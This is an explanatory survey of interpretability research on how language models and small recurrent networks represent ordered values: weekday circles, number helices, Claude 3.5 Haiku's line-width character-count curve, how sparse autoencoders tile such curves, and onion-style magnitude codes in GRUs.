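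The smooth transfer of probability that Wurgaft and colleagues saw suggests a second possibility, that a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday means the model assigns the two days equal probability. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", with five levels of preference between the two days. They read the layer 28 state at the final period, after the model had processed both names.

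The states formed two groups, each lined up with one of the two days, instead of moving along the arc as the balance shifted. Both groups moved toward the center as the sentence became less certain. For days two apart, the average distance from the center fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while the angle to the nearest day hardly changed. When the sentence favored the other day, between 76% and 95% of the states lined up with that day instead. The researchers analyzed the groups separately because averaging them would have given a point lined up with neither day, which could easily be mistaken for a state between the days.

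Five other ways of expressing doubt, including percentages and odds, gave the same pattern. The pattern is clearest for days two or three apart, because the groups for neighboring days are too close to separate cleanly. On this evidence, a spoke works much like a one-dimensional feature. Its direction gives the day, and the distance from the center reflects how firmly the sentence states that day.

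Time and doubt are only two guesses about what could lie in the gaps, so Gupta and colleagues also collected a broad sample of 49,678 web page excerpts, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They used a third of the excerpts to find the weekday plane in layer 28 and examined the rest. At first the gaps looked well filled, because states for the same day were typically 0.65 of the ring's radius from their center, and neighboring centers were only 0.90 of the radius apart.

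To see what caused the spread, they replaced the final weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven resulting states. This removes any shift that the context gives to all seven days equally, but it doesn't remove a rotation. If some contexts rotated all the days slightly around the ring, the states would still fill the arcs. Instead, the states formed seven clusters, and the typical spread fell to 0.23. Even if all of that spread ran along the ring, it would be about 13 degrees, roughly half the distance from a day to the midpoint between it and the next. Context therefore mostly shifts the whole heptagon without rotating it.

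These three experiments are stronger evidence for separate points than the sensitivity map is, because none of them depends on how low sensitivity is interpreted. They cover only Llama 3.1 8B, though, and the last two tested only layer 28, the same late layer that makes Wurgaft's smooth steering hard to interpret. Some unusual input could still land between days. But the early and late shifts that Engels and colleagues saw no longer support a continuous ring, since rain causes about as large a shift as the hour does.

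### Concepts with values in between

Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are an unfavorable case for continuity because English has names for the seven days but not for points between them. Hue, time and the number of characters in a line have many more values that a model may need to distinguish.

*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that hues form a continuous closed curve in a model that processes both images and text. The curve is uneven, because the hues that English speakers call green are crowded together. A model's representation of a concept can therefore be continuous and still be influenced by the words for it.

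*Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) describes a more direct test, with sequences of 11 images that change gradually from one concept to another. The model represented images between yellow and red as intermediate, and did the same for images of a man leaning between standing and lying down. Training on language could instead have collapsed the images into separate categories. But each sequence followed a straight line between its two concepts, so these examples are continuous without needing a second dimension.

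*MAxBench* (2026) proposes a general check for fitted curves. Researchers pick random points on the spline between the centers of a concept's values, insert each into the model, and see whether the output is a valid example of the concept. This would catch a curve that runs through meaningless states, but it would not distinguish a continuous ring from seven separate points, because a state between Monday and Tuesday passes if the model treats it as Monday. To make that distinction, researchers also need real inputs with known in-between values, which are easy to make for colors but hard to find for weekdays.

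## Curves for numbers and character counts, and how sparse autoencoders divide them

A model that adds numbers or tracks its position in a line of text has to distinguish a hundred or more ordered values. In several language models, these values lie on a curve that winds through a few dimensions. Sparse autoencoders divide such curves into short, overlapping pieces, so the same representation can look like either a single curve or a set of ordinary one-dimensional features.

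### A helix for numbers

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the 10,000 problems correctly. In GPT-J's states after the first layer, the first principal component rose almost in a straight line from 0 to 99. A Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, also showed strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10.

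To describe both patterns at once, the researchers modeled the state at a number a as

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100],

where the matrix C turns the nine numbers in the brackets into a vector in activation space. For 37, the nine numbers are 37 itself, (−1, 0) for period 2, (−0.81, 0.59) for period 5, (−0.31, −0.95) for period 10 and (−0.68, 0.73) for period 100. With a single period, the formula describes an ordinary helix, like a spring. With four, it describes four circles that share one straight axis. The researchers chose 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10. They found C by linear regression, after reducing the states to 100 principal components.

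To test whether a model uses the helix, the researchers ran the model on a problem such as 12 + 30 and replaced the state at 12 with the fitted helix's point for 37. If later layers read the number from the helix, the logit of 67 should rise. The table shows the largest average rise at any layer of GPT-J, for addition and five other tasks, as a percentage of the rise from inserting the whole state for the new number. The researchers compared the helix with the circles without the straight axis, the state's nine leading principal components, and a nine-term polynomial.

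| Task | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| Remainder of a after division by 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, the circles alone did nearly as well as the helix, so the straight axis contributes little. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so having nine free terms is not enough to explain the helix's success. But principal components beat the helix on three of the six tasks, so the number's representation probably has further structure that Kantamneni and Tegmark did not identify.

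They argue that GPT-J adds with the clock method. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of a and b to the last token. The MLPs of layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, and the MLPs of layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into logits. At some layers, the nine-number helix for a + b fitted the last token's state better than 27 principal components did, as judged by the effect on the answer. About 4,600 neurons, 1% of the total, were enough to answer 80% of the problems. When they replaced those neurons' inputs with fitted waves of the same four periods, the model kept about three quarters of its performance.

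However, they could not isolate the step in which the MLPs would multiply cosines and sines. The evidence shows that the model turns a helix for each input into a helix for the sum, but it could do that by other methods, including a version of the pizza algorithm. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B, which later turned out to use base-10 circles for calendar questions.

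### Which quantity a shape belongs to

In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same three models on addition and multiplication, reading the states at the equals sign. For each of 108 quantities, such as digits, carries and partial products, they asked whether the states form a recognizable shape. Fewer than half of the quantities had a list of related quantities drawn up in advance. For those, they also tested whether the shape belongs to the quantity itself or to a related one, and whether the model's answer depends on that shape.

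They compared how well six named shapes fit the states, with a penalty for unused flexibility. A plain helix with one period was best in only 2 of 1,457 comparisons. A ribbon, which is a helix whose radius changes with the number, was best in 1,208, and a torus, which combines two circles, was best in 230. These results suggest a more complex shape than a plain helix, but they do not contradict the earlier fit because the candidates did not include a helix with four periods.

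The ownership test matters more for the study of curves in general. In 23 × 17 = 391, the final 1 depends only on 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for the last digit may instead be detecting the model's representation of 21. The researchers therefore removed the directions of related quantities and fitted the shapes again. They counted a shape as inherited from those quantities unless its advantage over a smooth baseline grew after the removal. By this rule, 81% of 1,330 shapes were inherited, including every shape for a carry or an answer digit.

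Inherited shapes affected the answer about as often as the others. Replacing the shape's directions with their average lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, while doing the same to all the directions the probe had found lowered it by 12.6. Only 46 of the 1,330 cases passed every test. The thresholds were strict and the result depends on which related quantities the researchers listed, but a neat curve in a probe's output is weak evidence that the model represents that quantity separately.

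### Counting characters in a line

Much of the text that language models learn from has lines of limited width, as in emails and source code. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break such lines. In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. The next word should be "aluminum", but it would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model has to start a new line. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would fit. The model receives only tokens, so it must work out the number of characters in the line, the width of earlier lines and the length of a word it has not yet written.

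The researchers removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at line widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability at every width. The researchers then averaged Haiku's internal states after an early layer for each character count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variation among these averages, and the averages formed a twisting curve resembling a helix in the first three components.

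A linear probe could predict the count with an R² of 0.985, but this result alone doesn't show that the feature is one-dimensional. A linear probe can also score well when the values lie on a curve, because it fits the best single direction and most curves rise along some axis.

Two interventions tested the six-dimensional subspace. The first removed the count's leading components at one early layer, which greatly increased the model's prediction error when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. The second changed the count in the aluminum example by subtracting the average state for 42 characters and adding the average for another count, at three neighboring layers and the last two tokens. Doing this only within the six dimensions was enough to alter whether Haiku broke the line.

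### Turning one curve to meet another

The model stores the width of each earlier line on a second curve, at the line-break token that ends the line. It uses attention to compare the two curves and calculate how close the current line is to the limit. An attention head multiplies the current token's state by one matrix and each earlier token's state by another. It then takes the dot products of the results and draws the most information from the tokens with the largest products.

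Gurnee and colleagues found heads whose matrices rotate the count curve relative to the width curve, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. A single circle is enough to show why this works. Suppose each character corresponds to a turn of 2 degrees, and a head rotates the count by a further 10 degrees. The dot product of count i and width k is then

cos(2i + 10 − 2k),

with the angle in degrees. It is largest when k − i = 5. The head therefore responds most strongly five characters before the end of the line, whether the limit is 50 or 80.

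With a single direction, a head could not make this comparison. It could only multiply the count by the width, and the product does not indicate how much room remains. Forty-five characters in a line of 50 give 2,250 and 30 characters in a line of 80 give 2,400, although the first line has room for 5 more characters and the second has room for 50.

A single rotating head can't distinguish every distance from the end of the line. In Haiku, one such head produced similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters remaining. The model adds the outputs of about three of these heads with different offsets. Each output varies mostly in one direction, but their sum traces a curve of evenly spaced points in a plane. Changing the state within this plane also changed the prediction of a line break.

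The last step is linear. Late in the network, the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the likely next word occupy subspaces almost at right angles, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On ordinary text, this boundary predicted line breaks with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It does not account for words that take several tokens.

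Haiku builds the count curve with several heads as well. In the first layer, a typical head attends to the last line break for the first few tokens of the line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its output approximates the number of tokens times an average length of about four characters, with a correction for unusually long or short tokens. Five such heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads across two layers reach 0.97.

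This account led to a test on unusual inputs. Some of the counting heads also attend to the characters @@, which mark positions in files that list changes to code. Inserting @@ into the aluminum example drew their attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs tested reduced the probability of a line break only moderately, but a few, mostly related to code, reduced it sharply. Those few also tended to draw the heads' attention away from the line break.

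### Why the curve bends

On a straight line through zero, the vectors for successive counts differ only in length. If neighboring counts must be one unit apart, the vector for 150 has to be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Transformers rescale states to a standard length before most operations, which leaves only differences in angle. A line that misses zero spans less than 180 degrees measured from zero, so 150 counts would average at most a little over one degree each.

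A circle covers 360 degrees, which is only twice as good. If 150 counts go once around a circle of radius 1, neighbors are 0.042 apart. If the vector keeps its length but puts half of its squared length into a second circle, which the counts go around six times, neighbors are 0.18 apart. That is more than four times as far, because neighbors are 14.4 degrees apart on the second circle.

The extra bends make some distant counts resemble each other. In this example, counts 12 apart have a cosine similarity of −0.06, but counts 25 apart have a similarity of 0.75, because the fast circle has returned to its starting point. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing and found a fainter version in Haiku. They argue that it is the best compromise. Ideally, each count would be similar to its close neighbors and at right angles to all others, but this requires about as many dimensions as there are counts.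 If a network has only a few dimensions, the closest approximation keeps the largest waves of that pattern. The same mathematics produces the weekday circle.

A simulation without any language model produced the same shape. The researchers placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions and made each attract its six nearest neighbors on either side and repel the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve. In three dimensions, they formed a loop like the seam of a baseball, similar to the loops Modell and colleagues found for dates and colors.

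Two observations in Haiku support the idea that the bends are useful. The number of characters remaining has a smaller range than the full count, and two dimensions capture 92% of the variation in its curve. The count curve also becomes more curved from layer to layer as the model's estimate becomes more precise. Word co-occurrence, which explains the month circle, cannot explain the count curve directly, because no word in the text names the current count.

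### The curve in open models

Outside researchers cannot inspect Haiku's internal states, so attempts to reproduce the result have used models with public weights. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) covers part of the study with Llama 3.1 8B. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) covers several model families. Both are online reports.

T-Tech wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model predicted a line break in the right place. GPT-2 models scored 12 to 20%, and the best Gemma 2 model scored 78%. Pythia with 410 million parameters scored 64%, while the much larger GPT-2 XL scored 20%, so size was not the main factor. T-Tech suggests the training data made the difference.

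Linear probes predicted the count best in Gemma 2 9B, with an R² of 0.87, compared with 0.85 in Qwen3 8B, 0.79 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.36 in GPT-2. The signal usually peaked between the third and sixth layers, somewhat later than in Haiku. In every model except GPT-2, three principal components accounted for at least 94% of the variation among the average states, so the curve took up fewer dimensions than Haiku's.

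The reproduction confirms that models that break lines well have an ordered curve, but it did not include interventions. It also used a single line width, so the number of characters written determined the number remaining. T-Tech fitted a rotation to the curve in Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma 2 and got a full turn about every 155 characters, but the lines were 150 characters long, so this only means that the curve turns roughly once over the range tested.

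### Ten features or one curve

Gurnee and colleagues started from a dictionary of 10 million elements that they had trained on Haiku. They used a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but covers several layers at once. Ten elements responded to the character count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and the next from about 45 to 65, and the ranges grew wider at higher counts. At most counts, two of the ten were active.

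These ten features cover the curve in overlapping sections. Each has a fixed direction that points to one place on the curve. As the count rises, one feature weakens and the next strengthens, so their sum moves from the first place to the second. The ten directions closely reproduced all 150 average states, with slight kinks near the directions themselves, so the curve and the features describe the same information.

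The dictionary's main advantage is that it needs no labels. The researchers first tried probes and patching but made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. For example, they had not separated the current count from the line width. The dictionary elements showed which quantities to look for, and a graph of how the elements affect one another showed the order of the steps.

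But the dictionary also makes a simple operation look complicated, because a rotation of the curve becomes a long list of interactions between each count feature and each width feature. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax". Describing the computation with the curve avoids most of this complexity, since one rotation explains the behavior at every width. However, this requires knowing which quantity the curve represents and producing many inputs with known values of that quantity, which is easy for characters in a line but hard for most concepts. For the more semantic parts of the task, such as choosing the word "aluminum", the researchers used only the dictionary.

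A dictionary can tile a curve arbitrarily. On the artificial circles that Engels and colleagues tested, a second training run put the elements at different angles. For the character count, dictionaries of different sizes had elements with very similar ranges. The character-count researchers suggest that the start of the line provides a natural anchor. A circle has no starting point. Some count features split by line width. Three covered roughly 20 to 45 characters, and one of these responded more in texts with long lines while another responded more near the limit.

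### When tiling uses up the dictionary

If an autoencoder can always lower its loss by tiling a common curve more finely, a larger dictionary may add tiles when it could have found rarer features. Michaud and colleagues modeled this as a budgeting problem. Feature i appears in a share pᵢ of the states and receives nᵢ of the N dictionary elements. Training then chooses the nᵢ to minimize

Σ pᵢ L(nᵢ),

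where L(n) is the loss that remains on a feature when n elements cover it.

For an ordinary one-dimensional feature, the first element does all the work and a second adds nothing. The N elements therefore go to the N most common features. For a curved feature, L(n) might fall slowly, in proportion to n^(−β). Suppose all features behave this way, and the frequency of the i-th most common one is proportional to i^(−(1+α)). If β is larger than α, the number of features found still grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

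N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large finds only about 4.5 times as many features. One common curved feature can be enough to cause this shortfall. In a simulation where only the most frequent feature was curved, a dictionary with 100 million elements found 3 million features.

These values are plausible. The frequencies of elements in Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, suggest an α of 0.5 to 0.7, although tiling would distort this estimate. Autoencoders trained on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions gave a β of about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 elements.

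The strongest evidence against the worry is that artificial shapes whose points vary in distance from the center, as in the weekday cone, need few elements. The loss on them stopped improving at about two elements per dimension, one for each end of each axis. Most features in real models probably vary in intensity too. Michaud and colleagues also looked for crowded elements in the Gemma Scope dictionaries and found few with nearly identical directions. In one dictionary, the closest pairs each included an element that was never active in over 250 million tokens.

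They left open whether real dictionaries waste elements on curves. This did not happen with the character count, because larger dictionaries divided its curve in much the same way as smaller ones.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* describes three ways a dictionary can cover a curve. In capture, a small fixed group of elements spans the subspace that contains the curve, and the whole group is active at every point. In shattering, each element covers its own stretch of the curve and rarely overlaps with the others. In dilution, many redundant elements overlap, and no small group accounts for the whole curve.

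The researchers built artificial data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and flat disks, and trained dictionaries of 512 elements on mixtures of them. The dictionaries captured the shapes best when about four elements could be active at once. With fewer, the shapes were fragmented, and with more, they became diluted.

The next test used five types of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 64, 128 or 256 active elements. For concepts such as temperature, color and the year, the researchers picked the most useful dictionary elements one by one and measured how well they reproduced the concept's curve. The fit kept improving well after the number of elements exceeded the number of dimensions the curve occupies, which indicates dilution. No type of autoencoder represented a curve with its own compact group of elements.

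In the representation of years, some sparse autoencoder elements were active for every year with a particular last digit, while others covered a decade. Someone who examined only one element might see a feature for years ending in 4 and would have no reason to suspect a curve.

To find which elements belong together, the researchers modeled which ones are active at the same time. With sᵢ = 1 if element i is active and −1 if not, they fitted

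p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ).

Here hᵢ accounts for how often each element is active overall, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two elements. Links within a group are positive under capture. They are strongly negative under shattering because an element for Monday is almost never active together with one for Friday. Links of either sign therefore indicate that the elements share a curve.

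This method clearly separated the elements for colors, days and temperature, but comparing how similar their directions were did not. The clustering that first revealed the weekday circles relied on similar directions, so it may have missed many other curves. But the comparison used only three elements for each of three concepts. When applied to a whole dictionary, the new method recovered the curves for temperature, color and political bias, and also found one for uncertainty in scientific measurements.

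### Reconstruction error and the shape of a layer

A dictionary could also fail to reproduce curved representations accurately. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, studied this with 844 autoencoders from Gemma Scope, which cover all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. For a fixed number of active elements, they described the error of a dictionary with n elements as

A n^(−c) + B,

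where c is the rate at which larger dictionaries help and B is the error that remains however large the dictionary gets. Most layers had only two dictionary sizes in common, too few to estimate B, so the researchers set it to zero for the main comparison.

They then measured how strongly the states in each layer curve away from a flat surface in small neighborhoods. In the larger model, this curvature explained 93% of the variation in c across 42 layers. Larger dictionaries helped less where the states were more curved. This relationship could have arisen because both quantities change with depth, so the researchers also predicted c for blocks of layers they had left out of the fit. Geometric measurements predicted it better than any smooth function of depth did.

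In real layers, curvature tends to rise with the number of dimensions along which states vary, so the researchers used 150 artificial surfaces to separate their effects. On surfaces with at least seven dimensions, the number of dimensions explained 82% of the variation in how quickly error fell as dictionaries grew, while curvature explained 9%. Curvature explained 51% of the variation in the error left at the largest dictionary size, while the number of dimensions explained 23%. Autoencoders reproduced flat surfaces almost perfectly. A sum of a few active dictionary elements lies in a flat subspace, which can only approximate a curved surface.

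The title somewhat overstates the evidence. Zaher and colleagues could estimate a lasting error B at only six layers, and a much larger dictionary might still reduce it. They also measured the shape formed by all the states in a layer, so their results do not show which concepts account for the error.

### Fitting the curve directly

If the concept is known in advance, a dictionary is unnecessary. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, assumes that a state is the sum of a curve's point φ(z), which depends only on the concept's value z, and a second part that depends on everything else. An ordinary linear probe would look for a direction that predicts z itself. Modell's probe also learns which function of z to predict. It chooses a function f, weights w and an offset b to minimize

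Σ (f(zᵢ) − w · xᵢ − b)²

over the states xᵢ, plus penalties on large weights and on sharp bends in f. To exclude the trivial answer f = 0, it fixes the average of f at 0 and its variance at 1. It then looks for a second function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A regression of the states on these functions gives one direction for each, and together they trace the curve.

Modell applied this to Llama 2 7B with 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. The best-predicted function was close to the release year itself, a result that earlier researchers had taken as evidence of a linear feature for time. But the probe found other functions that the model's hidden states also represent linearly. After a rotation that made them as sparse as possible, five functions roughly separated the decades. For 17,381 places in the United States, a similar rotation produced functions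 that picked out individual states. A change of axes can therefore turn even a curve found without a dictionary into a family of local features.

To test whether the model uses the time curve, Modell took 1,400 works and added a multiple of φ(z) for each year from 1950 to 2019 or 2020 at the end of the title. The model then completed a sentence about the release date. This steering raised the probability of a year within two years of the target, most strongly at layers 8 and 14, and had no effect from about layer 20 on. Except for targets in the 1950s, it hardly changed how often the model answered with a year. Modell describes the result as "some success". The experiment did not compare steering along the curve with steering along a single straight direction.

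The method needs many labeled examples, perhaps tens of thousands for the largest models. It also assumes that a title's release year is independent of its other properties. This is unlikely, because songs from the 1950s differ from recent ones in genre, artist and wording. Part of the fitted curve may reflect those properties, just as many of the shapes in arithmetic reflected a related quantity.

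## Onion encodings in recurrent networks

A weekday circle or a number curve lies in a fixed subspace that researchers can swap or steer. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes small recurrent networks that mark each position in a list by magnitude, so no position has a subspace of its own. The researchers had trained the networks to repeat short lists, and found this code after two searches for subspaces failed in the smallest networks. They call it an onion representation because the network reads the list by peeling off one layer at a time.

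### How a gated recurrent unit stores a list

Unlike a transformer, which keeps a hidden state for every token, a recurrent network has one hidden state of fixed size and updates it after every symbol, so this state has to hold everything the network will need later. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced the gated recurrent unit, or GRU, which learns how much each symbol should change the state. The update is

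h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_{t−1} + z_t ⊙ u_t.

Here h_{t−1} is the old state, u_t is the proposed new content, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The update gate z_t holds one number between 0 and 1 for each entry, or channel, of the state. At 0 the channel keeps its old value, and at 1 it takes the new one. (Cho and colleagues defined z the other way round.)

The network computes the new content from the current symbol's vector x_t and the old state:

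u_t = tanh(W x_t + U (r_t ⊙ h_{t−1}) + b).

The network learns the matrices W and U and the offset b during training. The tanh function keeps every entry between −1 and 1, and the reset gate r_t can suppress parts of the old state. Both gates depend on the current symbol and the old state, so their values can change from symbol to symbol.

Older recurrent units replace their whole state at every step. *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) points out that a GRU instead keeps its existing content and adds new content on top of it. The onion code depends on this additive update.

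A GRU can write each symbol at a smaller scale than the one before by closing its gates step by step. If the new content depends only on the current symbol, the state after three symbols weights the first by z₁(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃), the second by z₂(1 − z₃) and the third by z₃. If all three gates are 0.5, the weights are 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, so the latest symbol is the strongest. If the gates close from 0.9 to 0.1 to 0.01, the weights are 0.80, 0.10 and 0.01, so the earliest symbol is the strongest.

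### Two symbols in two dimensions

Take two symbols at right angles, a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), and three positions with the scales 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The list b, a, a becomes

1 × (0, 1) + 0.1 × (1, 0) + 0.01 × (1, 0) = (0.11, 1).

To read the list back, we look for the largest entry. It is the second, so the first symbol is b. Subtracting 1 × b leaves (0.11, 0), so the next symbol is a. Subtracting 0.1 × a leaves (0.01, 0), so the last symbol is also a.

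The two entries of any such state add up to 1.11, so all eight possible lists lie on one straight line. The table shows them in order along that line.

| First entry of the state | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | bbb | bba | bab | baa | abb | aba | aab | aaa |
| Second symbol | b | b | a | a | b | b | a | a |

Here, a linear probe for a yes-or-no property cuts the line at one point. A cut at 0.5 always identifies the first symbol. The second symbol alternates along the line, so separating its two values would take three cuts, and the best single cut classifies only six of the eight lists correctly. For the third symbol, the best single cut classifies five correctly, while guessing would get four.

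Swapping subspaces also fails because all the variation lies along one direction. Copying the component along that direction from another run transfers the whole list, while the perpendicular component contains none of it. The state is still a weighted sum of symbol vectors, as the additive claim in the linear representation hypothesis requires, but no dot product can recover the later symbols from it.

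The scales have to shrink fast enough that the largest layer outweighs all the smaller ones combined. Csordás and colleagues built a toy network in which each scale is 0.4 times the one before. All the later symbols together then weigh at most 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + …, or about 0.67 times as much as the current one. Any ratio below one half keeps this total below the weight of the current symbol. With a ratio of 0.6, the list b, a, a, a would give a total weight of 1.18 for a against 1 for b, and the reader would wrongly start with a.

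In this toy network, the researchers set the scales by hand and trained only the symbol vectors and the output weights. The scale starts at 1 and shrinks toward 0 while the network reads the list. When the network starts to repeat the list, the scale jumps to −1 and again shrinks toward 0. The network feeds each symbol it outputs back in as its next input, and because the scale is now negative, adding the symbol removes it from memory. All five training runs reached perfect accuracy on new lists.

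### Three hypotheses about the repeat task

The GRUs learned the same task without hand-set scales. Each network received a list of one to nine symbols, drawn at random from a set of 30, followed by a marker to start repeating. It then had to output the list in the same order, receiving its own last output as input at each step. The researchers trained networks with 48 to 1,024 channels on a million lists and tested them on 5,000 others. Networks with 48 channels repeated 95% of the lists without a mistake, those with 64 channels repeated 97%, and the larger ones repeated nearly all.

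All of the network's information about the list has to pass through its state at the end of reading. Csordás and colleagues tested three hypotheses about how that state stores the list. The table shows how often an intervention based on each hypothesis made the network output exactly the intended list, averaged over five training runs.

| Hypothesis | 48 channels | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
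| A subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| A subspace for each pair of neighboring positions | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion scaling | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The first hypothesis, which follows directly from the linear picture, is that each position has its own subspace. The researchers tested it with a variant of distributed alignment search that also learns which rotated coordinates belong to which position. Positions can therefore have subspaces of different sizes, and some coordinates can stay free for other information, such as the length of the list.

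Suppose the intended output is b, d, a, c. The base list could be x, d, y, c, which is wrong in the first and third positions, and the source list could be b, k, a, m, which is right in only those two. Copying the subspaces for those positions from the source into the base should make the network output b, d, a, c. This worked almost perfectly in networks with 1,024 channels and never in networks with 64.

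The second hypothesis was that the network stores pairs of neighbors. In the list b, d, a, c, these are (b, d), (d, a) and (a, c). Pairs are convenient for a network that receives its own output, because after writing d it can find the pair that starts with d and output the second member. Pairs alone would not be enough to repeat a list such as a, b, a, c, where a has two different successors. The networks repeated such lists correctly, so those that store pairs must also have another mechanism.

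Pair subspaces explain the networks with 256 channels and about half of the interventions at 128, but almost nothing at 64. The figures in the first two rows are not strictly comparable, because the single-position test changed about half of the list at once, while the pair test changed one symbol at a time. Part of the improvement at 256 channels may therefore come from an easier test.

The third hypothesis came from inspecting the update gates. In a network with 1,024 channels, the gates closed sharply and at different positions. A channel whose gate stays fully open through the third symbol and then closes holds only that symbol's content, so channels whose gates close at different times give each position its own subspace. In a network with 64 channels, all the gates closed gradually and together, so the network wrote each new symbol at a smaller scale, as in the worked example above.

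To replace the symbol at position j, the researchers added a scaled difference of two vectors to the final state:

h′ = h + s ⊙ (x_new − x_old), with s = gγ^j + βj + b.

Each of the 30 symbols has one trained vector x, separate from the vectors that the GRU uses. The scaling terms g, γ, β and b each have one trained value per channel. With g = 10, γ = 0.1 and the other two at zero, s is 1, 0.1 and 0.01 at the first three positions. In the toy example, changing the middle symbol of b, a, a to b then means adding 0.1 × (−1, 1) to (0.11, 1), which gives (0.01, 1.1), the state for b, b, a.

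The GRU's own weights stayed fixed. The intervention succeeded 87% of the time at 64 channels, where both kinds of subspace had failed. In a control, fixing γ and β at 1 reduced accuracy to 21%. This removes the exponential decay, but it also forces the scale in every channel to grow by exactly 1 per position. The control therefore shows that the scaling matters, but not whether the exponential term is the reason.

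### Reading one layer at a time

The intervention receives the old symbol as an input, so it shows how to write to the state but not how to read from it. The researchers therefore trained several probes to recover the list from the final state. At 64 channels, a linear probe scored 1%, a small nonlinear network that predicted all positions at once scored 4%, and a new GRU that took its own previous outputs as input scored 98%.

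These scores must refer to whole lists, because guessing would get about 3% of single symbols right. So the linear probe's 1% doesn't show that it fails at every position. In the toy example, a linear probe reads the first symbol perfectly but still fails on the whole list.

Another probe was based on the onion hypothesis. A small classifier picks the symbol that dominates the state, the probe subtracts that symbol's vector at the scale for its position, and the classifier runs again on what remains. This probe recovered 97% of the lists at 64 channels and 92% at 48. Together with the failure of the one-shot probes, this is strong evidence that the network stores the list in layers that must be removed in order.

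Removing a layer requires identifying the symbol it holds. The GRU's output step does this by scoring the state against all 30 symbols, but that step lies outside the recurrent update. Feeding the output back in gives the update the exact symbol instead of a noisy estimate. Without feedback, the update would have to identify the dominant symbol before subtracting it.

A GRU probe without feedback did this for only 25% of the lists at 64 channels and 10% at 48. Csordás and colleagues call such decoding impossible, which is a little too strong given the 25%, though that is still far below 98%. At 1,024 channels, where the network stores positions in separate subspaces, the probe without feedback made almost no mistakes.

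A second set of networks received only a blank symbol at each step of the repeat phase instead of their own output. Even the small networks in this set relied on subspaces. At 64 channels, the pair intervention succeeded 95% of the time and a linear probe recovered 89% of the lists. This result also answers the objection that the search used in the first set of experiments might be unable to find subspaces in a small state, since it found them here in states of the same size.

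### Why small networks use the code

Csordás and colleagues attribute the onion code to a shortage of dimensions. A network that gives every combination of symbol and position its own direction has to distinguish 30 × 9 = 270 directions (they give 300) in a 64-dimensional space. With an onion code, it has to distinguish only 30 directions and can reuse them at every scale.

A lack of space can't fully explain why networks with 64 channels learn an onion code. Five two-valued coordinates can distinguish 32 symbols, so giving each of nine positions its own subspace takes only 45 coordinates. Networks without feedback also repeated the lists perfectly with 64 channels and no onion code. Feedback makes an onion code usable, and networks with feedback learn it in training even though separate subspaces could also have worked.

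Even by this count, 48 channels leave few spare dimensions, because the network must also track its position in the list. Among networks without feedback, only those with 48 channels failed to learn the task well, while networks of that size with feedback repeated 95% of the lists. At this size, the onion code probably does make up for a lack of dimensions.

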